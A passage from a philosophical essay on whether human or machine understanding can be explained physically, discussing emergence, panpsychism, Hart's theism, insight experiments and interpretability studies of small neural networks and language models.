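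In the same year, Brian Leiter and Michael Weisberg objected that few scientists or philosophers hold the view Nagel was attacking, that physics can in principle explain everything. Biologists do not derive their theories from physics, and they do not need to in order to study how reasoning evolved. The biologist H. Allen Orr suggested in 2013 that we may struggle to see how matter produces minds because our brains, which also evolved, cannot grasp some connections. Tyndall had made a similar suggestion in the nineteenth century. If Orr is right, this difficulty is not evidence against materialism, but materialists cannot promise the explanation Nagel wants.

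Nagel tentatively proposes that nature includes laws that favour the development of life and mind, without any God who intends it. The writer in Commonweal, a theologian, welcomes this but thinks that the world's intelligibility ultimately depends on an infinite mind. Neither suggestion explains how the parts of a brain give rise to insight. Nagel distinguishes how minds came into existence from what they consist of, and laws that favour minds could explain only the first. Even if matter tended towards understanding from the start, that would not explain what happens in a pupil's brain when she sees that the leftover units make a pair, or why that is a case of seeing it.

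## Emergence rejected as an explanation, 2006 to 2026

Naturalists often answer Nagel's question about what happens in the pupil's brain by saying that her insight emerges from the activity of her nerve cells. Since 2006, several philosophers have objected that this only names the problem. They accept weak emergence for things like liquids but deny that minds follow from the arrangement of matter in this way, and they think strong emergence explains nothing.

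### Liquids and experience

Galen Strawson argued against emergence as an explanation in *Realistic Monism* (2006), which appeared with seventeen commentaries, as Stubenberg notes in *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature*. Strawson begins with liquidity. No single water molecule is liquid, but many together are, because they slide past one another instead of locking into a lattice. The forces between molecules also explain why heating a thin layer of oil evenly from below makes hexagonal cells form on its surface. Strawson says that getting a liquid from such molecules is as easy as getting a cricket team from eleven things that are not cricket teams.

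He thinks experience is different:

1. Experience is real, and everything real is physical.
2. If experience emerges from matter, something about the matter alone must account for it, even if only God could understand how.
3. Nothing about matter that wholly lacks experience could account for experience.
4. So at least some of the basic constituents of matter already have experience of some kind.

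Strawson would bet that all of them do, which makes him a panpsychist.

The second premise rules out strong emergence, which Strawson calls "brute" and says would be a miracle every time it happened. Broad could answer that emergence doesn't break a law of nature, as a miracle would, because emergent properties follow laws of their own. Strawson allows that the basic properties of matter may have no explanation, so Broad could ask why a basic law about brains and experience should need one. Strawson also compares people who call this emergence to Humpty Dumpty, who made words mean whatever he liked. That is a fair complaint about the word, but Broad could stop using it and still argue that there is such a law.

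Strawson supports the third premise with a comparison. He imagines someone claiming that points with no size could make up things that have a size, and he calls this absurd because a point has no room for anything. But in geometry, a line a metre long consists of points that have no length, and its length depends on the distances between them. Strawson also says that if such a case turned out to be possible, he would conclude only that it was a poor comparison with experience. The comparison therefore gives the premise little support, and he admits that the premise rests on an "unargued intuition".

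An obvious objection is that people once thought life could not come from lifeless matter. Strawson replies by imagining a machine that copies a child atom by atom. He argues that science could explain how the copy breathes and grows, but not what it feels. He adds that many people in the seventeenth century thought animals' bodies were simply machines, yet found experience as puzzling as we do. This is good evidence that life and experience pose different puzzles, but not that the puzzle of experience has no solution.

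Like Nagel's and Chalmers's arguments, Strawson's applies to the proof about odd numbers only if seeing why it works is partly an experience.

### Whether we can see that neurons cannot think

Plantinga's *Against Materialism* bears more directly on understanding because it concerns what thoughts are about. His example is the belief that Marcel Proust is a subtler writer than Louis L'Amour, who wrote westerns. If materialism is true, this belief is something like an event among nerve cells. Plantinga says we could count the cells, trace their connections and measure how fast they fire without finding any hint that the event is about Proust or anything else.

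Plantinga's argument is a version of Leibniz's mill with neurons in place of machinery. He claims we can see that neurons couldn't produce a thought, just as we can see that the number seven couldn't weigh five pounds. This is a stronger claim than that we fail to see how neurons could do it.

He considers two apparent counterexamples. Cells in a frog's brain fire when a fly passes, but he replies that mercury also rises when a room gets warmer, and a thermometer has no beliefs about the temperature. A sentence on a computer disk is about something, but only because people use it that way. Both replies are fair, but Millikan's theory is meant to go further, by giving a signal a meaning that nobody assigned and allowing the signal to be wrong. If we could just see that no physical process has content, we should be able to see that her theory fails. Yet its critics have had to argue against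 it, using cases such as the frog and Swampman, an imagined duplicate of a person formed by chance in a swamp.

Plantinga also says we can see that neither an elephant nor a set containing only an elephant could be a proposition. He mentions, though, that the philosopher David Lewis thought such a set could be one. If experts disagree about an example he chose for its obviousness, we should be cautious about a less obvious one. Plantinga concedes that the impossibility of thinking matter is not as clear as the impossibility of a red proposition.

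Peter van Inwagen, a materialist about human beings whose reply Plantinga quotes at length, agrees that a physical thing that thinks is mysterious, but says that a non-physical one is equally so. In his view, we notice the mystery more easily in the physical case because we can picture neurons at work and see that nothing in the picture is connected with thought, whereas we have no clear way to picture a soul. He adds that nobody can represent how any underlying process, physical or not, would generate thought.

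Plantinga answers that being unable to picture something does not show that it is impossible. Nobody can picture a thousand-sided figure clearly enough to tell it from a hundred-sided one, yet such figures are possible. He also denies that a soul needs an underlying process in order to think. In his view, a soul has no parts, so it thinks directly, just as an electron has a negative charge without doing anything to produce it. A brain could think only through the interaction of its parts.

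This explains why a dualist need not describe a mechanism, but it doesn't make thinking less mysterious. Physicists have good reason to treat charge as basic, because they can use it with a few laws to calculate how atoms bond and how currents flow. But the claim that souls simply think doesn't explain why we can think about Proust only after learning of him, or why a blow to the head stops us thinking. Plantinga calls the dependence of thought on the brain perhaps the strongest argument against dualism, though he doesn't consider it strong.

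### Hart on computers and magic

In an excerpt from his *Roland in Moonlight* (2020) published in Church Life Journal, the American theologian David Bentley Hart tells naturalists that either a new physical property reduces to the properties of its ingredients, or "emergence" is a name for magic. Like Mill, he uses water as an example. Chemists can explain why water puts out fires, because it is hydrogen that has already burned.

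Many naturalists will accept this choice and say understanding reduces to its ingredients, as a computer's abilities do. Hart replies that only a computer's physical behaviour follows from its parts. He argues that its computing comes from the people who designed it, and so is not emergent. This resembles Searle's claim that nothing computes unless somebody treats it as computing.

But a half-adder that came together by accident would respond to voltages just as a manufactured one does, so its organisation does not depend on a maker. Hearts also have a function, although no engineer made them. Hart would say that living things have natural purposes, which modern science wrongly left out of its account of nature. Naturalists would say that natural selection gave hearts their function and might do the same for brain states. The computer example does not favour either view.

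### Whether an algorithm can compress a novel

In *All Things Are Full of Gods*, Hart (2024) uses a conversation among four Greek gods to argue that mind cannot come from matter. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *One to Zero*, the god Hermes points out that a short instruction can replace a thousand repetitions of the same twenty numbers, but we can't usefully shorten a random sequence. He claims that the more precise a text's meaning is, the more random its letters are. He concludes that the letters of *Anna Karenina* are "utterly random" and that no conceivable algorithm could reproduce them.

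Researchers have measured how far language models can compress text without losing any of it. *Information Capacity* (2025) describes the method, which depends on the probability that a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. The more likely a piece is, the shorter its code. A word with a one in two chance takes one bit, and a word with a one in 1,024 chance takes ten. Someone with the same model can make the same predictions and recover the text exactly.

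Computers usually store each English character in eight bits. *Llamazip* (2025) reports compressing six samples of Wikipedia, and the table compares the results with random text and with Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports Shannon's figure.

| Text | Bits per character | Times smaller than at eight bits |
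|---|---|---|
| Random letters and spaces | 4.75 | 1.7 |
| Wikipedia, least compressible sample | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Wikipedia, most compressible sample | 0.7 | 12 |
| English, Shannon's estimate | 0.6 to 1.0 | 8 to 13 |

Wikipedia is an easy case, because its files contain repetitive formatting and the model had probably seen many of the pages in training. But Shannon based his estimate on people guessing the next letter of passages they did not know, so English prose is far from random.

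The New Atlantis also takes Hart to mean that words become harder to predict as a story goes on. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that models needed fewer bits per character as they saw more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. Lufkin and colleagues found that in long documents, more distant text kept improving the predictions at every distance they measured, though each doubling of the distance helped less than the one before. Poetry fits Hart's view a little better, because models needed more bits per character for poems and the number seemed to level off. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to the poems themselves or to what the models had read in training.

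Hart is right that no short formula could produce a novel. *Anna Karenina* has about two million characters in English, so even compressed to one bit per character it would take up about 250,000 bytes, not counting the model used to compress it. But this does not show that the novel's meaning makes it hard to compress, since the same number of meaningless random letters would take up nearly five times as much space.

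None of this shows that language models understand what they compress. Hart also says that a language model has no more idea what its words mean than an abacus has of what its beads stand for. That claim does not depend on his mistake about compression, and people who agree with Searle about the Chinese room will accept it.

### A mind already seeking truth

Hart's case for his own view, as he outlines it in Church Life Journal, goes roughly like this:

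1. To understand any particular thing, a mind must already be seeking truth as such.
2. Truth as such is not one of the things in nature.
3. So all understanding depends on something beyond nature.
4. The world is open to being understood, which would be an astonishing coincidence unless mind and world had a common source.
5. So the source of both is an infinite mind, in which being and knowing are the same.

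The first premise is partly right. A pupil who wonders why two odd numbers have an even sum wants the true explanation, and won't be satisfied if her teacher only repeats that they do. But she could want the truth about this question, and later about others, without seeking a single thing called truth. Similarly, a chess player can try to win every game without trying to win one ultimate game. Hart allows that someone might doubt whether "truth" in his sense refers to anything real, but says our minds work as if it did. That concession makes the third step hard to reach.

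The fourth step raises a question that naturalists should answer. Natural selection offers at least part of an answer, since creatures whose minds did not fit the world at all would not have survived long. The last step depends on Hart's view that whatever exists must be intelligible, and that nothing could be wholly intelligible without being the thought of some mind. But a thing can be knowable without anyone knowing it, just as sugar is soluble even if nobody puts it in water.

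Hart (2016), in *Mind, Soul, World*, called the conclusion he was working towards "theistic idealism". Christianity Today quotes passages from his 2024 book in which he says that mind is the primal reality and that Atman is Brahman, a Hindu formula that identifies the self with ultimate reality.

Even reviewers who share some of Hart's religious commitments have doubted his conclusion. Brown (2025), in *Book review*, recommends the book to anyone who thinks consciousness easily reduces to physical properties, but says Hart moves too quickly to the view that everything is ultimately one mind. Brown thinks Christians should keep their options open, since some version of physicalism might be true. Wayfare's *The Mysteries of Mind* praises the case against materialism but says it leaves readers free to choose.

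Brennan (2026), in *David Bentley Hart*, is harsher. He finds the case for mind as a basic part of reality reasonable, but criticizes Hart for logical jumps and selective use of sources. He says Hart spends about a hundred pages attacking Dennett without specifying which of Dennett's works he means. Brennan concludes that Hart restates old answers and fails in his aim of finding a better way to speak about mind and nature. The faults Brennan describes make it difficult to check whether Hart has answered his strongest opponents, but they do not refute Hart's argument about emergence.

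### Explaining strong emergence

Hart and Strawson both assume that strong emergence would be inexplicable. Philip Woodward, in *Explaining the Ontological Emergence of Consciousness*, follows Elanor Taylor in denying this. He says a strongly emergent property may have an explanation, though not one of the familiar scientific kind.

Woodward's explanation depends on a difference between two ways of working together. People can lift a car together because each of them can lift part of its weight, but they can only form a club collectively, since no member forms a part of it individually. Woodward suggests that the basic constituents of matter have a collective power to produce consciousness, which they exercise only in suitable arrangements.

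Woodward's collective power meets Strawson's demand for something in matter that accounts for experience. But Strawson anticipated a similar proposal, that matter is "proto-experiential", and objected that the word only means that matter has whatever it takes to produce experience. The collective power is open to the same objection. If all we know about it is that it produces consciousness, it explains consciousness no better than a power to cause sleep explains why a pill makes us sleepy.

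Woodward therefore tries to say more, and lists four problems he has to solve:

- How do particles act together? People forming a club can talk to one another. Woodward speculates that particles in the brain may do it through quantum entanglement, a physical link that can connect particles even at a distance.
- When do they produce consciousness? He suggests that it happens when a system links its senses to its behaviour and has subsystems that can pull it in different directions.
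- Which object has the resulting experience?
- What determines which experience it is?

Woodward's answer to the question of when is the most relevant to understanding. Someone carrying a hot plate to the table feels an urge to drop it and an urge to hold on to it. Woodward argues that nobody can choose between two plans without understanding what they involve, and that consciousness makes this understanding possible. This would explain why understanding is useful. But a self-driving car can choose between braking and swerving without understanding what either means, so conflict alone does not seem to require understanding. Woodward also admits that he does not know how many conflicting subsystems are needed, and that a number like fourteen would look arbitrary in a basic law of nature.

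### How small minds could combine

Panpsychists avoid strong emergence by treating experience as fundamental, but they must explain how many small subjects of experience could make up one person. James raised this problem with the example of twelve men who are each given one word of a sentence. Sam Coleman argues in *The Real Combination Problem* (2014) that the problem cannot be solved if the smallest parts of matter are subjects.

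Coleman thinks that the qualities of experience might combine as patches of paint combine into a picture. Points of view are another matter. When hydrogen and oxygen combine, the atoms change but survive in the water molecule. He imagines two tiny subjects, Red and Blue, that experience nothing but red and nothing but blue, and asks whether they could combine in this way into a larger subject called Ub:

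1. If Red and Blue combined to form Ub, their points of view would survive as parts of Ub's.
2. Red's point of view contains red and excludes everything else, and Blue's contains blue and excludes everything else.
3. Ub experiences both colours together, so neither of these points of view is part of Ub's.
4. So Red and Blue have not combined to form Ub.

Coleman adds that if Red vanished but the redness stayed, Ub would not notice any difference.

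The second premise is open to doubt. Blue sees only blue, but it need not experience the absence of red. Similarly, a shopping list that contains only bread can become part of a longer list that also includes milk. Coleman could reply that a point of view is everything present to a subject at once, so adding red to Blue's point of view would replace it with a different one. A panpsychist who disagrees still has to explain how one point of view could be inside another.

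Coleman's own solution is that matter has qualities such as redness that exist without anyone experiencing them. Subjects arise when these qualities come together in the right way. This is close to Clifford's mind-stuff, and it gives up the idea that a subject must consist of subjects. Coleman therefore has to explain how an arrangement of things that are not subjects can produce one, which is much like the problem materialists face. A panpsychist also has to explain understanding. Even if many tiny experiences of colour combined into one large experience, that would not explain how anyone sees that two leftover units make a pair.

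### One infinite mind and many finite ones

Hart objects that panpsychism only moves the problem of mind down to the level of atoms. He starts with an infinite mind, so he does not have to explain how smaller minds combine into larger ones, but he does have to explain how one mind gives rise to many.

Hart suggests in Church Life Journal that finite minds are like light refracted in a prism. But a prism can spread light into colours because it is made of glass, which is not light. If everything is ultimately mind, Hart needs to explain what corresponds to the glass.

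Coleman's argument about points of view also raises a problem for the reverse idea, that human minds come from one infinite mind. Suppose I am thinking of a number and you don't know which. An infinite mind would know the number, so your ignorance cannot simply be part of its point of view. If you are that mind in a restricted form, we need to explain how restricting it could produce someone who doesn't know what it knows. Forgetting things or attending to only one thing at a time leaves a person with fewer thoughts but doesn't create a second person. Coleman mentions the view that we are splinters of a universe-sized subject, but sets it aside by assuming that human subjects are real in their own right.

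Hart could adopt the traditional Christian belief that God creates finite minds instead of dividing into them. That would avoid the problem of division, but it wouldn't explain how finite minds understand anything. It also fits poorly with his statement that, considered in terms of its ultimate goal, "the mind is God". Brown calls Hart's account of how the divine thinks through us "irritatingly vague", and he is right on this point.

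The Templeton Foundation's *What If Fundamental Reality Has Mental and Material Aspects* proposes a compromise in which every entity has both a mental and a material side. This removes the need to derive many minds from one, but it raises the panpsychist's problem of how the mental sides of many small things could form one person's mind.

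## What would count as an explanation of understanding

Hart and Woodward disagree about what an explanation has to do. Hart calls emergence magic unless the new property reduces to its ingredients, while Woodward thinks even a strongly emergent property can be explained. Philosophers also disagree about what understanding is, so two people can agree on every fact about a brain or a machine and still disagree about whether anyone has explained how it understands.

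### Four standards

The strictest standard is deduction. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson argued in 2001 that we have explained something in physical terms only if someone could deduce it from the physical facts by reasoning alone. In their example, someone who knows what "water" means is given a description of every particle in the world, along with facts about conscious experience, such as how water looks and tastes. She could work out that H₂O is the liquid in the rivers and taps, and therefore that it is water. Because she is given the facts about experience, the example does not show that they follow from physics. To explain understanding in this way, we would need to say what we mean by the word and then show that some physical description implies that a creature understands in that sense.

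Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker had rejected this standard in 1999. They argued that scientists accept that water is H₂O because this is the simplest explanation of why the two behave alike, not because they deduced it. They imagined future historians, some studying Mark Twain and others Samuel Clemens, who are amazed that the two men did the same things. Once the historians realise there was only one man, they have nothing left to explain, and it makes no sense to ask why Twain was Clemens. Similarly, if an insight simply is a certain brain process, nobody has to explain why the process comes with an insight.

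This is a good reply to someone who asks why two things always go together when they are really one thing. But a believer in strong emergence can accept the same evidence and say that a special law connects the brain process with the insight. Block and Stalnaker can answer that an identity is simpler than a law. Chalmers has objected that an identity nobody can deduce would be a basic assumption, much like a law.

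A third standard is functional analysis confirmed by intervention. An analysis alone shows only how a system could work. To find out whether it does work that way, we change one part and check whether the result matches the prediction. For example, if we cut the output wire of a half-adder's AND gate, adding 1 and 1 should give 0. Such a test can establish how a system does something, but not whether what it does is understanding.

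Nagel demands that the existence of reasoning beings be no mere accident. This suggests a fourth standard, that an explanation should make understanding an expected outcome. The evolutionary explanation of eyes meets this standard fairly well, since eyes evolved separately in vertebrates and octopuses, and sight is useful in many environments. But someone could know this without knowing how a retina works, so an explanation can meet this standard and fail the others.

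### What has to be explained

If a firefighter tells a child that faulty wiring caused a house fire, the child knows why the house burned down but may not know how wiring could start a fire. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses this example to separate knowing why from understanding why. In Wei's logic, ordinary understanding requires two explanations, one of the fact and one of why that explanation works. In the proof about odd numbers, the first is that each number leaves a unit over, and the second is that two leftover units make a pair. Wei's logic does not define what it is to have an explanation, and philosophers have given at least three accounts.

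Alison Hills argued in 2015 that understanding why something is so consists of a set of abilities. Someone with these abilities can follow an explanation, give it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. A pupil who understands the proof about odd numbers should be able to work out that three odd numbers have an odd sum, because one leftover unit has no partner. Teachers test understanding this way. But a pupil keeps these abilities while she is asleep, so an account of them does not yet describe what happens when she sees why the theorem holds.

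Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, ask what makes such abilities reliable. Their answer is that a person who understands a subject has a mental model of its structure, which helps her to predict facts about it. Whatever she can predict she need not store separately, so the model also compresses the facts. They express this with a formula:

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

L(D) is the length of the data, L(M) is the length of the model, and L(D|M) is the length of what we still have to record once we have the model. Suppose we list whether the sum is odd or even for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. The list takes a million bits, one for each pair. The rule "Even if both are odd or both are even, otherwise odd" takes fewer than 500 bits at eight bits per character, and it gives every entry in the list, so L(D|M) is zero.

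Not all compression brings understanding. Johannes Kepler replaced two decades of planetary observations with three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the observations by writing them in shorthand, without learning anything about planets. Queloz and Beckmann say that the stenographer's method depends on patterns in the notation, while Kepler's laws depend on patterns in the planets' motion.

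This deals with the stenographer but not with a pupil who has only memorised the rule about odd and even sums. Her rule is about numbers and predicts every entry in the list, yet she may not see why it holds. Queloz and Beckmann can say that her understanding is shallow, since they hold that deeper models are more compressed, more accurate and cover more. The idea of leftover units, for example, also covers sums of three numbers, which her rule does not. This answer is reasonable, but it treats seeing why the rule holds as having a better model, and some philosophers think it is something else.

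David Bourget argued in a 2017 article that grasping a proposition depends on conscious experience. His example is a person who sees no colours but believes, because others have said so, that ripe tomatoes are red. She can draw many correct conclusions from this belief, but Bourget thinks she does not grasp it. The example is persuasive for colours, but it is harder to say what experience someone needs in order to grasp a theorem about a space with a thousand dimensions.

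### Which combinations could succeed

Whether anyone could explain understanding depends on which account we combine with which standard:

| Standard | Understanding as ability | Understanding as a compressing model | Understanding as conscious grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Possible in principle | Possible in principle | Impossible if Chalmers is right about consciousness |
| Identity | Possible | Possible | Possible, though a special law would fit the same evidence |
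| Tested functional analysis | Possible | Possible, and partly achieved in small networks | Can find what accompanies the experience |
| Expected outcome | Possible, through selection and learning | Possible, through the need to predict and to teach | Possible only if the experience makes a difference to success |

The first two accounts are incomplete without a theory of intentionality, such as Millikan's, because a pupil who explains why a sum is even has to say something about numbers, and a model of the planets has to be about planets. If we have such a theory, and it appeals only to causes and history, nothing in these accounts seems to rule out a physical explanation of understanding.

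Naturalists can reach the verdict they want by choosing to explain abilities, and their critics can reach theirs by choosing to explain conscious grasp. When we say that a pupil has seen why a theorem is true, we usually mean both that she can now do certain things and that something has become clear to her, so an account of only one of these leaves out part of what we mean.

Queloz and Beckmann offer an explanation of the fourth kind. People need to anticipate events, and their models have to be small enough to remember and use. People also rely on one another, so they need to show others quickly that they know a subject, and to teach it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that these pressures push human understanding towards a few simple principles. Where the main pressure is to predict accurately, as in large climate models and neural networks, they expect accurate models that nobody can follow.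 Their argument would explain why people look for short proofs, but not why following a proof involves any experience.

### Sudden insight in people

Psychologists can study the moment when something becomes clear. In 2004 Mark Jung-Beeman and colleagues gave people word puzzles, such as finding a word that goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). When people said the answer had come suddenly, electrodes on the scalp had recorded a burst of fast activity over the right temporal lobe about 0.3 seconds before they pressed a button. Pressing a button takes a fraction of a second, so the burst may mark the insight and not the work that led to it. The researchers also found a stronger slow rhythm at the back of the head about a second before the button press, and thought this might be the brain shutting out what the eyes were seeing.

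Experiments on sleep give better evidence of work that people are not aware of. In Löwe, Petzka and colleagues' *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments in a perceptual insight task* (2025), people watched clouds of moving dots and learned by trial and error which of two buttons to press. At first only the dots' direction indicated the right button, and on the hardest trials just 5% of the dots moved together. Shortly before a break, the dots' colour began to indicate the right button too, but nobody told the participants. During the break they lay in a dark room for 20 minutes, each holding a plastic cup that would probably fall and wake them if they slept deeply. They then did 500 more trials. The researchers counted participants as having had an insight if, by the end, they got more than 85% of the hardest trials right, which was practically impossible without using colour.

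Of the 68 people in the final analysis, about 86% of those who had reached the deeper sleep stage, N2, had the insight, compared with 64% of those who reached only the lightest stage, N1, and 56% of those who stayed awake. In a 2021 experiment by Célia Lacaux and colleagues, people solved number problems without knowing there was a hidden shortcut. The pattern was almost the opposite, with 14% finding the shortcut after N2, 83% after N1 and 30% after staying awake. Löwe and colleagues copied much of that procedure but used a different task, so different kinds of insight may benefit from different kinds of sleep. In both experiments, the groups depended on how deeply participants happened to sleep, and people who fall asleep easily may differ in other ways.

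Even if sleep does help, these people discovered only that colour indicated the right button. There was no further reason for them to find, because the experimenters had arranged it that way.

Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025), in *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, looked for what changes in the brain during an insight. They scanned 31 people trying to recognise objects in 120 stark black-and-white pictures. Each looks like meaningless blotches until one suddenly sees, say, a dog. After each answer, participants rated how sudden, pleasant and certain it had been, and the researchers added up the ratings to measure the strength of the insight.

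The researchers compared the pattern of brain activity half a second after a picture appeared with the pattern when the participant pressed a button to report recognising the object. In two regions of the visual cortex that help us recognise objects, the pattern changed more when the insight was stronger, though the effect was small. To find out whether the new pattern was related to the object, they measured the similarity between the brain's responses to each pair of pictures and compared it with the similarity computed by two artificial networks, one trained on images and the other on text. In both regions, the match improved more between the start and the solution when the insight was stronger, so the activity came to reflect what the picture showed. Activity in the amygdala and hippocampus, which are involved in emotion and memory, also increased with the strength of the insight. Five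 days later, the odds that participants remembered an object were about twice as high if they had recognised it with a strong insight as with a weak one.

Strong feelings of insight accompanied 65% of the correct answers but also 41% of the wrong ones. This is evidence that a feeling of sudden clarity is not enough for understanding, since someone who sees a dog in a picture of a snail can have it too.

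These experiments offer some support for the view that insights are brain processes, because they begin to show which processes vary with insight. They are still far from a tested functional analysis. Nobody altered the patterns in the visual cortex to see whether an insight would follow, and recognising a hidden dog is much simpler than seeing why a theorem holds. Nor could anyone deduce from the scans that recognising the dog also felt like anything.

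### A network that adds on a clock face

Researchers can examine and alter every part of an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network of the type used in language models to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gave the right answers for these pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the pairs left out of training rose to nearly 100%.

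Nobody had programmed a method of adding into the network. Nanda and colleagues worked out how it added by examining its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another. The method is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees and 8 + 6 is 2.

1. The network turns each number into an angle. On the ordinary clock, 8 becomes 240 degrees and 6 becomes 180. It represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which give the horizontal and vertical position of a point on a circle. These are −0.5 and −0.87 for 240 degrees, and −1 and 0 for 180.
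2. It combines the two angles using rules from school trigonometry:
   - cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
   - sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The results here are 0.5 and 0.87, which give the position of 60 degrees. It compares this position with every possible answer C by computing cos(A + B − C), which is 1 if C is at the same angle and lower otherwise. On this clock 60 degrees is 2 o'clock, so 2 gets the highest score.

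With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers would have almost the same score. The network therefore uses five circles at once. On the circle labelled 14, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn, and the other four circles take larger steps. The table shows the scores of three possible answers to 55 + 71 if all five circles count equally:

| Answer | Circle 14 | Circle 35 | Circle 41 | Circle 42 | Circle 52 | Total |
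|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Three of the circles would nearly accept 21, but the other two reject it. Only 13 gets a full score on every circle.

No single unit in the network adds the two numbers. Of the 512 units in its middle layer, 433 each respond mainly to the two numbers' positions on one circle, with activity that rises and falls as the numbers go round. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each unit in a simpler network gives a noisy and biased signal. The units on each circle are spread evenly around it, so their errors cancel when the network combines their signals, and the right answer wins something like a majority vote.

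Experiments that altered the network's activity support this analysis. Nanda and colleagues found ten patterns of activity in the middle layer, two for each circle, that carry the cosine and sine of the sum. Removing everything else from the layer's activity halved the network's error. When they removed only these ten patterns, the network did worse than if it had treated all 113 answers as equally likely.

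The sudden improvement in training had a gradual cause. The network memorised its examples in about 1,400 passes, then built up the circular method over the next 8,000, while its answers to new pairs remained poor. Those answers improved abruptly only as it lost what it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues had trained the network under constant pressure to keep its weights small, and without some such pressure it never got beyond memorising. Löwe and colleagues suggest that sleep may help insight in a similar way, since connections between brain cells seem to weaken overall during sleep, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how closely the two processes correspond.

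The network's ability to add meets the standard of deduction, because anyone who has the weights and knows trigonometry can work out why its answers are right. It is also close to an expected outcome. For a simplified network, He and colleagues proved that several circles compete within each unit during training, and that which one wins depends on the random starting weights.

This is hard to reconcile with Havlík's *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), which holds that nobody can derive what such networks do as a whole from the activity of their units. The paper mainly concerns large networks, where changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion can alter the result of training as much as starting afresh. But a system's behavior can be that sensitive and still follow completely from its parts. Weather is also sensitive in this way, and nobody infers that storms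 have powers beyond those of air and water.

A correct functional analysis may not be the only one. According to *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), networks of similar design often use another method, called the pizza, which can be pictured as taking the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7 o'clock, and doubling that angle gives 2. If the numbers are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, which gives no direction, so these networks also need several circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the clock and the pizza as versions of one procedure, in which each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers and the groups together leave only one. In November 2026, *Grokking Can Be Steered* reported that networks trained with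 several learning rules all scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on a test where a known clock network had scored 0.85 and a pizza network 0.17.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a network that produces its answers as images. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found it in a network that multiplies on a clock with 113 hours. Earlier analyses had found no simple pattern in such networks because they had looked for patterns that suit addition. The network turns multiplication into addition by adding exponents. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Leibniz's visitor to the mill may also have failed to find an explanation of perception only because he lacked the right description of the parts.

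### Three kinds of understanding in language models

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the clock network understands. They think understanding is seeing connections, and they distinguish three varieties of it in language models and similar networks.

Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear. At each stage of processing, a language model's activity is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's space that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The activity moved far in this direction when the bridge was mentioned in various languages or shown in a picture, and rarely otherwise. When the researchers set the activity in this direction to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about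 its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. The main evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without access to the board or the rules. Othello is hard to follow from a list of moves because one move can flip many discs from one colour to the other. The researchers kept a quarter of all possible openings out of the training, yet the network still predicted legal moves in games that began with them. The researchers could also read the contents of all 64 squares from the network's activity almost perfectly. Even a simple method was enough, provided they looked for which discs belonged to the player about to move instead of which were black. When they altered the activity to flip a disc, the network predicted moves that were legal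 on the altered board.

Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that explains them, and the clock network is Beckmann and Queloz's main example.

A sceptic can object that we may be able to read something from a system that the system does not represent. Scientists can find jet streams in a climate model even if nothing in the program stands for one, and nobody says that the program understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that Othello-GPT stores the board in a simple form and that altering the stored board changes its moves as we would expect. This is a good reply because it shows that the network uses information about the board, though it does not show that understanding a board takes more than using such information.

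Their case for the clock network is weaker. They say it meets the main conditions philosophers have set for understanding why something is so, including the ability to draw the right conclusions, which Hills describes. But Hills also requires the ability to follow an explanation and give one, and this network can only output one of 113 numbers. It gives 13 for 55 + 71, which is an odd sum of two odd numbers. The theorem that two odd numbers have an even sum fails on this clock because 113 is odd, so going once round turns an even sum into an odd one. The network's answers are consistent with this explanation, but it has no way to express the explanation in its output. The network better fits the account of understanding as a compressing model. Its weights outnumber the 12,769 answers it replaces, but a small part of its activity computes those answers. On that account, though, it is hard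 to see why a pocket calculator, which also replaces a huge table of sums with a compact mechanism, would not understand addition.

Beckmann and Queloz raise a further problem for larger models, which usually apply many methods at once, some much better than others. To add 36 and 59, one part of Claude 3.5 estimates that the sum is about 92 while another works out that it ends in 5. In models reasoning about syllogisms, researchers found a mechanism that follows the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible can override it. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a right answer from such a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a person. Some evidence suggests that researchers can separate these methods. When they removed the weights that mattered for only a few inputs, a model recited memorised text much less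 but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

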